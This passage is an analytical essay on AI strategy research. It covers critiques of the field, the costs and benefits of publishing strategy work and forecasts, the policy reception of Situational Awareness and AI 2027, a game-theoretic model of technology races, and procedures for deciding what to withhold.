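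Smaller decisions are easier to trace because the people who made them can explain why. An employee of one grant-maker wrote that a report on animal-welfare strategy had helped the organization decide to start funding work to help fish. Very few people in government publish such explanations.

### Has abstract strategy work run out of ideas?

In 2019, a commenter took the scarcity of standout results from strategy research as a bad sign. Some of the research was private at the time, and another commenter had heard of a "fair bit" of discussion in shared documents at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI.

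The lack of visible successes from private research is good evidence against large breakthroughs but weak evidence against useful advice. An idea that reshaped a whole field would be hard to miss, whereas a private memo that led a foundation to drop a bad grant would leave almost no trace. Suppose we start at 50% that private research works. If outsiders would notice a success 90% of the time, seeing none should lower our estimate to about 9%. If they would notice it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

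Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum made a more detailed criticism. They thought there was very little room for strategy research without data or tactics, and that the effective altruism movement had "mostly exhausted it" in existential risk. Given the money and talent that had gone into places like the Future of Humanity Institute, they expected to be able to name more specific valuable results from the previous five years than they could. The remaining questions seemed to them either intractable or answerable only by people who knew a particular organisation or government from the inside.

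The critic did accept that the method had worked before, for example in finding that humans are much more likely than nature to cause our extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower. Some philosophers trust this argument less because only survivors can make it. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most 0.05% per century.

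This finding may be the best thing strategy research has produced. It moved attention from asteroids and volcanoes to technology, and it doesn't depend on which estimate of AI risk is right. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, which many people think is far too high. But even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI alone is more than seven times the figure for natural risks.

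The critic suggested gathering facts instead, and listed jobs that someone could simply go and do:

- collect better data on what goes into AI research and what comes out, since the existing attempts were substantially incomplete
- draw up a list of AI milestones that forecasters could use
- interview American officials to find out what they understand about AI
- write accessible summaries of why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did.

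The critic expected whatever reduces strategic uncertainty to look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like Newton working out mechanics, and was reluctant to call it research. Rozendal answered that the best company strategies draw on a great deal of research by employees and consultants, and that executives' debates raise questions that research then has to answer. If the work is closer to executive debate, people inside governments, companies and foundations should do it. 80,000 Hours leans the same way, guessing that independent researchers are usually less effective because they get less feedback and have fewer ways to influence anyone.

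Kristoffersson agreed that strategy research without any data or tactics is useless, but thought a little data could support a lot of valuable work, and that choosing which data to collect is itself a strategic question. He also pointed out that research had produced the idea of reducing existential risk. The critic accepted this but doubted that more research of the same type would find anything comparable. The critic added that Convergence could prove this doubt wrong by producing valuable results within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but warned that foundational work may take time.

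Seven years later, the critic's list still looks sound. Epoch AI now collects much of the data on computing power, spending and benchmark scores, and METR's time horizons are the kind of milestone the critic wanted. The AI Futures Project could not have built its timeline models without such measurements. But people collected these data because others had already argued that AI might be dangerous, which supports Kristoffersson's point that strategy determines what to measure.

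There are fewer clear examples of new ideas from abstract work. The warning that a failed pause could be worse than no pause is important, but it rests on an older observation that computing power can pile up while AI development lags behind, which Bostrom discussed in 2014. 80,000 Hours recommends newer work such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, on how people might lose influence even if no AI rebels, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, on neglected problems other than misalignment. The critic was wrong if the dangers these papers describe turn out to be real.

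### Could the field's advice do harm?

Cremer and Kemp posted the first version of *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They support studying existential risk but argue that the field's dominant outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", builds contestable moral beliefs into its results. The approach combines three such beliefs: longtermism, the view that there is great value in humans becoming, or giving rise to, something more than human, and the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, partly by bringing more happy people into existence.

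These beliefs affect which outcomes count as existential risks. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe included any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A world where people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject this conclusion. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories to which the field's outlook belongs.

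The critics concede that an unpopular view may still be right. Their criticism also doesn't undermine much of the work on AI, since killing billions of people is wrong on nearly every moral view. The contested beliefs matter more for a proposal such as a permanent ban on superintelligence. If Bostrom's definition is right, the ban might be an existential catastrophe, but someone who only wants humanity to survive in decent conditions could happily accept it.

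Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good. Ord regards AI as the largest existential risk, yet his book recommends research into making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect a hidden assumption that powerful technologies will arrive whatever anyone does. They cite as a counterexample the 1976 treaty against hostile uses of weather modification, which seems to have ended most research on it. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because weather weapons had no commercial market. But others in the field have moved towards their position since 2021. The AI Futures Project's Plan A recommends an international slowdown, though it still ends with superintelligence in 2040.

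Critics also worry that fear of extinction could justify extreme government powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. One study of natural disasters found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disasters, though badly run countries may simply have both more emergency powers and more deaths. None of these examples began with research on existential risk, so they show that the danger is plausible but not that the field has caused such harm.

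### What the critics heard back

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), the forum post that announced the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had been through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. She also wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared offending funders.

The funders who replied said they were not offended. MacAskill offered to help find money for criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that whoever had predicted the organization would be angry did not speak for it. The fear of offending funders may still have done harm, because a researcher who drops a paper for that reason never learns that they wouldn't have minded, and the field loses the paper.

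Readers' objections to the argument were more substantial. One thought the paper covered too much and asserted more than it argued. For example, the paper called bans simpler than speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, but didn't address the case against bans. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list open questions, somewhat like a research agenda, and that nobody asks the field's main texts to answer every objection. Another reader saw a contradiction in opposing both rapid technological progress and global governance, since China, Russia and the United States would hardly give up useful technologies unless something made all of them comply. That is the strongest objection, and Plan A needed mutual inspections and a treaty to get around it.

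The longest dispute was over Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Cremer and Kemp describe as arguing for extreme surveillance. Several readers objected that Bostrom said only that such surveillance might be necessary if technology makes the destruction of civilisation very likely by default. They added that he was unsure whether it does, and that he discussed the dangers of surveillance himself. Cremer replied that how people perceived the paper mattered more than what Bostrom intended, and that he had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications at the top. The objectors were right about what Bostrom wrote, but Cremer raised a real risk, because a busy official may read only the box.

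One grant recommender disagreed with parts of the paper but commented that it had made them question some assumptions, and that they now put less weight on the idea that technological development is inevitable.

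## Should strategy research be published?

A 2019 post by Rozendal and colleagues asked researchers to publish their strategic insights unless doing so would create information hazards. In reply, the computer engineer Wei Dai mentioned the private discussions at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. Dai had no access to these discussions, and the post's acknowledgements suggested that Rozendal and colleagues had none either. Outsiders could try to join them, persuade the insiders to go public, or start a separate public discussion. Dai leaned towards a separate discussion because different settings produce different biases, and noted that Bitcoin came out of an informal online forum rather than a university or a company.

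Rozendal agreed, but another researcher thought that public strategy work probably did more harm than good, because good work would run into information hazards and bad work would spread confusion. Rozendal called this a very strong claim and offered counterexamples, including Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. The other researcher replied that a private process can produce good public results, and doubted that public discussion had led to Drexler's report. They disagreed more about thinking in public than about publishing finished work.

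The critic who had objected that nobody can predict this domain worried most about *attention hazards*, the risks of causing harm by drawing attention to an idea that is already available. A commonly cited example is that al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. The critic declined to go into detail in public, which is consistent with the worry but makes it hard to assess.

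### What outsiders can correct

The physicist Niels Bohr thought that openness was a democracy's best weapon. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) tried to explain why that might be true even though openness also informs one's enemies. He distinguished between ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and cherished errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. He argued that scientists working in the open fight over cherished errors in journals and meetings, while in a secret project the fight becomes political and the stronger side wins.

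Publishing strategy research lets people with no stake in its conclusions check it. Suppose a foundation has spent $50 million on a campaign that its director designed, and a junior analyst concludes that the campaign raises the risk of a catastrophe. If the analysis stays inside the foundation, the director decides what happens to it.

Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work for a while. People who set up a new organisation in an emergency, as American scientists did at the start of the Second World War, bring the habits of open science with them, and the abuse of secrecy for personal advancement spreads only gradually. If he was right, a secret group's early successes are a poor guide to its later performance.

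Kantrowitz's essay offers few examples, and readers have found counterexamples. Companies routinely develop products in secret. America's National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking method, years before academics published it, and neither the agency nor the big defence contractors obviously got worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. But unlike companies and code-breakers, strategy researchers rarely find out whether they have succeeded, so they depend more on critics. Kantrowitz's argument is therefore stronger for strategy research than for the military technology he was writing about.

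Bostrom makes a similar point about AI companies in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argues that companies can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because capabilities get more objective tests. Outside criticism is therefore likely to improve safety work more than capabilities work.

The history of *AI 2027* supports this. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The forecasting company FutureSearch also studied the timeline models and expected superhuman coders later than the AI Futures Project did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Yet titotal, a stranger working from the published code, still found errors that the forecasters agreed to correct. (Public criticism does not always settle who is right. The forecasters drifted towards FutureSearch's dates during 2025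 and back towards their own in early 2026.)

Publishing also helps newcomers, who otherwise have to work out every argument again and guess whom to trust. It can also give policies a public justification. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and it can't offer reasons that it keeps secret. In the debate over President Reagan's missile-defence programme, Kantrowitz saw rival authorities give conflicting interpretations of classified information, and the public could not judge between them. He proposed unclassified research, kept separate from the secret programme, to give the debate a basis in fact.

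Publication is less helpful for avoiding shared blind spots. Suppose each of four groups has a 50% chance of missing some crucial consideration. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they all start from the assumptions of the same influential paper, the chance could be close to 50%. Groups that work separately and then publish keep most of the benefits of both independence and publication, which is roughly what Rozendal's opponent in the 2019 discussion recommended.

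### How publication can do harm

Opponents can use a published plan to predict what the planner will do. Even a plan without technical details can reveal some, because readers can ask what the planner must believe for the plan to make sense. In another LessWrong discussion about secrecy, one participant gave the example of the Space Shuttle. The American government justified it as a way to save money, but the figures did not support this. The Soviets assumed that the Americans had found a secret use for it, and built a copy to be ready. If there had been a secret use, they might have worked out what it was.

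The example also shows a danger of secrecy. The Soviets did not believe the official explanation, so they built an expensive spacecraft in response to a secret use that did not exist. Rivals who can't see each other's reasons may assume the worst, which is one reason governments sometimes benefit from being spied on.

The same participant worried that if someone expects powerful AI soon because two techniques would work well together, publishing that reason might lead an engineer to combine them. Another participant replied that such predictions are usually wrong, and a wrong one reveals little that would help an engineer. Wrong predictions also most need criticism, since safety researchers may be planning their work around them.

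Bostrom's paper is about AI companies, not strategists, but it helps to separate the kinds of information that a strategy paper might contain.

| What is shared | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and code | Helpful in the near term, but could leave the leading developer with too small a lead to stop for safety work |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else |
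| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

Bostrom thought that openness about science might do little harm while advanced AI was far off, because the ideas would spread anyway before the final stage of AI development. This argument is weaker now that some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research within a year or two.

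Most strategy research concerns risks, plans and expected progress, so Bostrom's analysis supports publishing much of it. The analysis is least clear about timelines, because people react to them.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps to cause what it predicts, and a *self-defeating* forecast helps to prevent it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that two governments will start an AI race if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each 10 percentage points in a published forecast raises the chance by 6 points. An analyst who honestly publishes 20% raises the chance to 32%. The only forecast that equals the chance it produces is 50%, since 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%. Publishing that forecast would be accurate, but it would make a race two and a half times as likely as publishing nothing.

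Suppose a catastrophe has a 40% chance if nobody warns of it, and that each 10 points in a published forecast lowers the chance by 6 points. Publishing a forecast of 40% cuts the risk to 16%, so anyone grading such forecasts would conclude that the analyst exaggerated. A forecast of 25% would match the resulting risk, but that risk would be nine points higher than if the analyst had published 40%. So we can't judge a public forecast only by whether it came true, and forecasters who care about their scores may publish the lower, less useful number.

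The *AI 2027* team wrote in a footnote that they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped their scenario would not happen. There is no reason to doubt them, but their intentions do not determine how readers react.

### What followed *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argued that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to stay ahead of China. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that it "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. Some effective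 altruists blamed their own movement, which had helped to form his ideas. Others replied that nobody in the movement had wanted an arms race.

The commission's recommendation came five months after the essay, but that doesn't show the essay caused it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American talk of an AI race back to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for much more military spending on AI, and the chip controls followed in 2022. So Aschenbrenner did not start the talk of a race, though he may have directed it towards superintelligence.

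Transformer's article stresses companies' commercial motives and draws on a forthcoming paper that its author is co-writing. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supported some of the organisations in the story. None of this affects the dates of the earlier events.

The essay could have made a difference without being the only cause. If the commission had a 50% chance of making its recommendation without the essay and a 60% chance with it, the essay accounts for a sixth of the 60%. To estimate the real figures, we would need to know what the commission's staff were drafting before June 2024 and what they read afterwards.

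If talk of a race were self-fulfilling, we would also expect China to respond. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, but two years later there was little sign that it had. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had made no concerted effort to pool computing power for an AGI project, though a secret effort might look the same from outside.

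There is some evidence that talk of an AI race can undermine people who favour caution. In the summer of 2025 the American government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told an American researcher that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. But the plan was official policy, not strategy research. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes sense only if a rival is certain to race, and that such certainty is implausible, partly because one can influence whether the rival races.

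Aschenbrenner also acted on his own forecast by starting a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. By October 2025 it had grown to more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so the fund can't have sped up construction much. But critics quoted by Fortune suspected that he had turned "hype into a hedge fund pitch", and readers have reason to be more careful with a forecast when the forecaster profits from others believing it.

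### What followed *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that the AI 2027 team wanted to reach a wide audience. A story feels more real than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to finish it. The team included a hopeful ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

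*AI 2027* reached a wide audience. Vice President JD Vance mentioned it in public and, when asked about slowing AI down, did not dismiss the idea. People who work on AI policy disagreed about what this meant. One thought that beating China was already Washington's default aim for every new technology, so *AI 2027* could hardly be blamed for it, and found Vance's openness to a slowdown encouraging. Another warned that reading a scenario is a long way from changing policy because of it. Nobody has identified a government decision that would have been different without the story.

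The forecast could also change in translation. One article in a mainstream Chinese outlet retold the story with a timeline that left out everything about China. Its readers would have learned that superintelligence might come soon, but not that a race was expected to make it dangerous. A cautious writer, an editor or a censor might have made the omission.

The clearest harm was to the forecasters' credibility. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled when they pushed back their dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by the time they published, but the title kept the earlier year. He and Lifland have since moved their dates earlier, but officials who felt misled may not listen to the new forecasts.

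Publication also brought rebuttals. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argued that Aschenbrenner's faith in the steady progress of deep learning was unjustified and that a later date for superintelligence would change which policies make sense. Because he had published his essay rather than sending it privately to officials, anyone could read both sides. But a rebuttal helps only if it reaches the people who believed the original, and the commission still made its recommendation.

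### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a mathematical model of two states racing to develop a powerful technology that might cause a disaster. They used it to study whether rivals are safer when they know how advanced each other's technology is.

1. Each state has a capability x, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
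2. Each state chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. If it wins, s is the chance that its technology works without a disaster.
3. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s.
4. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. State 1's chance is e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is zero, the winner is random. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, and if m is 30, it gives 95%.
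5. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − η, where η is the *enmity* between them. When η is 1, a state thinks its rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers compared three situations: unknown capabilities, where neither state knows even its own; private capabilities, where each state knows only its own; and public capabilities, where each state knows both.

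The difference is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and η is 1, the model's formulas give the following results.

| Capabilities are | The winner's safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1 | 0 |
| Private | half its capability, up to 1 | 8% |
| Public | its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 23% |

Suppose the states have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If these are private, the stronger state chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If they are public, it sees that its rival is just behind and cuts safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%. But if the weaker state's capability is only 0.2, making capabilities public is safer, because the leader sees that it can choose full safety and still stay ahead. The risk then falls from 10% to zero.

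Public knowledge is worse on average here because close races are more common than races between two weak states. The two capabilities are within 1 of each other 44% of the time, and both are below 2 only 25% of the time.

Public knowledge can be safer when luck matters more. A small lead no longer ensures victory, so a state that sees a close rival gains less by cutting safety, and both states quickly become more careful when knowledge is public. In one example calculated by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. A 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found public knowledge more dangerous, but it assumed that the best performer always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the new model, points out that this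 result holds only for highly decisive races.

The researchers illustrated the model with cases from the Cold War. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The public launch showed him that the Soviets were close rivals, and the United States sped up its programme. That same month Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans could not check his claim, believed that they were far behind, and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 and found that the Soviets had four.

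These cases illustrate the model well but test it only weakly, because the researchers chose them to fit it. In both, the United States was also responding to the same rival at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the American effort came from the satellite and how much from the boast.

Strategy papers rarely reveal a state's capabilities, but they can change what a government believes about m and η. An essay raises the m that officials act on if it persuades them that a lead of a few months would decide everything, and it raises η if it persuades them that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction. In the model, higher enmity makes states choose less safety, and a more decisive race is usually more dangerous, so an essay can increase the danger without disclosing any secrets. *Against racing to AGI* argues that being first might not bring a decisive advantage, and publishing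 that argument should reduce the danger if officials believe it.

The model also assumes that both states know a disaster is possible and how much safety is needed to prevent it. Real governments may not know this, and published research on the danger is one way they could learn it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A race may therefore leave governments with less information about the danger when they need it most.

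### Judging a single paper

General arguments are not enough to decide whether a particular draft should be published. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed questions about whether publishing AI research would do more to help people misuse it than to help others stop them.

- Would attackers find the idea anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another?
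- Could they understand and use it, or would they need other skills and resources too?
- Would defenders already know about the problem?
- Does a good defence exist, and would enough people adopt it at a reasonable cost?

The people who gain most from a publication are those skilled enough to use the idea but not to discover it.

The answer varies between fields. Software makers can often fix a reported flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, so computer-security researchers tend to publish, usually after warning the maker. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the locks of buildings where one master key opens every door, and those locks can't be fixed remotely. Some viruses have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the case for openness was weaker in AI than in software security, from which AI researchers had borrowed most of their arguments.

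Their main example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions and released them in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile.

These questions also apply to strategy research. Suppose a treaty requires data centre inspections, and a researcher finds a flaw in the inspection plan that would let a country cheat. Suppose also that the inspectors have a 40% chance of spotting the flaw on their own, and that a country will use any unrepaired flaw it knows about. The table uses invented numbers for the chance that somebody exploits the flaw.

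| Would a cheat find it anyway? | Could inspectors repair it? | Kept secret | Published | Only inspectors told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 72% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 5% | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| 20% | 50% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

In the top row, for example, a secret flaw is exploited if the cheat finds it (0.9) and the inspectors have not found and repaired it (1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), so the probability is 0.72. Publishing is better than staying silent only in this row, where the cheat probably knows already and a repair is likely. Telling only the inspectors is better than either in every row, provided they can keep a secret. But if the treaty lets the United States and China station inspectors in each other's data centres, some of the inspectors work for the potential cheat.

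Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, arms races or the general benefits of science, so it can't settle whether to publish a timeline. Its questions still help with attention hazards. A researcher can ask whether the people who might react badly to an idea have already noticed it, and whether the people who might react well have noticed it. By 2024 American officials had been hearing about a race with China for seven years, so they learned little from another warning about it.

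### When anyone can publish

Researchers often reason that if they don't publish an idea, somebody else will. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ignore this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, because everyone with the idea can make the same excuse.

Suppose ten people independently write much the same harmful text, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. With 30 people, it is 96%. The most optimistic person's mistake decides the outcome for the whole group, an effect Bostrom and colleagues called the *unilateralist's curse*.

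The curse is weaker when people's mistakes are linked. If all ten have read the same arguments and would make the same mistake, the probability stays at 10%. Strategy researchers' mistakes are probably partly linked. The curse also matters less for ideas that are hard to find, because fewer people have to decide whether to publish them.

A partial remedy is to ask others before publishing. If each of the ten authors publishes only when two independent peers agree that the text is safe, each mistakenly publishes it with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and the probability that at least one does is about 1%. This also means that fewer harmless papers get published. If people wrongly judge a harmless paper to be dangerous 10% of the time, an author working alone will publish it 90% of the time, but the author and two peers will all approve it only 73% of the time.

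Giving everyone a veto produces the same curse in reverse. If ten independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a valuable paper, and one objection is enough to stop it, they will block it 65% of the time. A majority vote makes both kinds of error much less likely. With the same 10% error rate, the chance that at least six of the ten are wrong is about one in 7,000.

Someone with an idea that seems obvious but that nobody has published should also consider that others may have had it and kept quiet, perhaps for good reasons or because each assumed that somebody else would write it up.

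### Between publishing and silence

Sharing drafts privately is the easiest compromise. In 2019 Rozendal mentioned a network in which researchers could share sensitive drafts. Readers can catch ordinary errors, but they are usually the author's friends and colleagues, who share many of the author's assumptions. A private network also excludes outsiders who would have noticed what the insiders missed.

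A claim that something is too dangerous to discuss is hard to check. Suppose Alice says she has a dangerous idea but cannot explain the danger without giving the idea away. Bob has only her word for it, and she may be hiding a weak argument. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of secrecy suggested that Alice tell Carol, whom both trust, and that Carol tell Bob whether the danger is real.

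*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a formal procedure for this. A committee decides whether a team may withhold something. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it must still name an external reviewer for the more important claims. The committee's members sign an entry in a public log, so everyone can see that something is being withheld and who approved it. This would answer part of Kantrowitz's complaint, since a director could not hide an embarrassing finding without outside help. The procedure would take a small research group a lot of time.

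Governments could review papers before publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes this as a way to enforce limits on research that makes AI more capable, possibly with software to speed up the checks. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act already classifies nuclear weapon design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government stop the publication of patent applications. Giving governments this power over strategy research would be dangerous, because much of that research criticises them. Kantrowitz noted that Reagan's 1982 order on classified information had to forbid officials from using secrecy to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency and mistakes.

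Researchers can release part of their work and withhold the rest. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends sharing as much as possible with the public and giving sensitive findings only to vetted experts and authorities. Forecasters can publish their timeline and state how much of it rests on reasons they won't share, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed. If readers learn that base rates account for 70% of a forecast and undisclosed technical ideas for the other 30%, they can check most of it and discount the rest.

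Organisations have chosen very different publication policies, and some have changed them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, announced that it would keep new research private by default, but by 2024 it had made informing the public and policymakers a priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* appeared online with redactions. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal access and then redacted some of their evidence, which left outsiders arguing about what it had contained.

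Companies keep research secret partly for commercial reasons, and their staff can't always choose whether to publish. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) says that Kokotajlo wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold while he worked at OpenAI. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was also limited in how far he could speculate in public. He left in 2024 and published *AI 2027* a year later. Until then, some of the most detailed strategy work on the race was available mainly to one of the companies in it.

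Researchers can publish a paper later but can't take it back, so when they are unsure, it often makes sense to share it with a few readers first and then with more. But each round takes time. If a paper warns of a danger two years away and its author spends a year consulting readers, policymakers will have one year to act instead of two.
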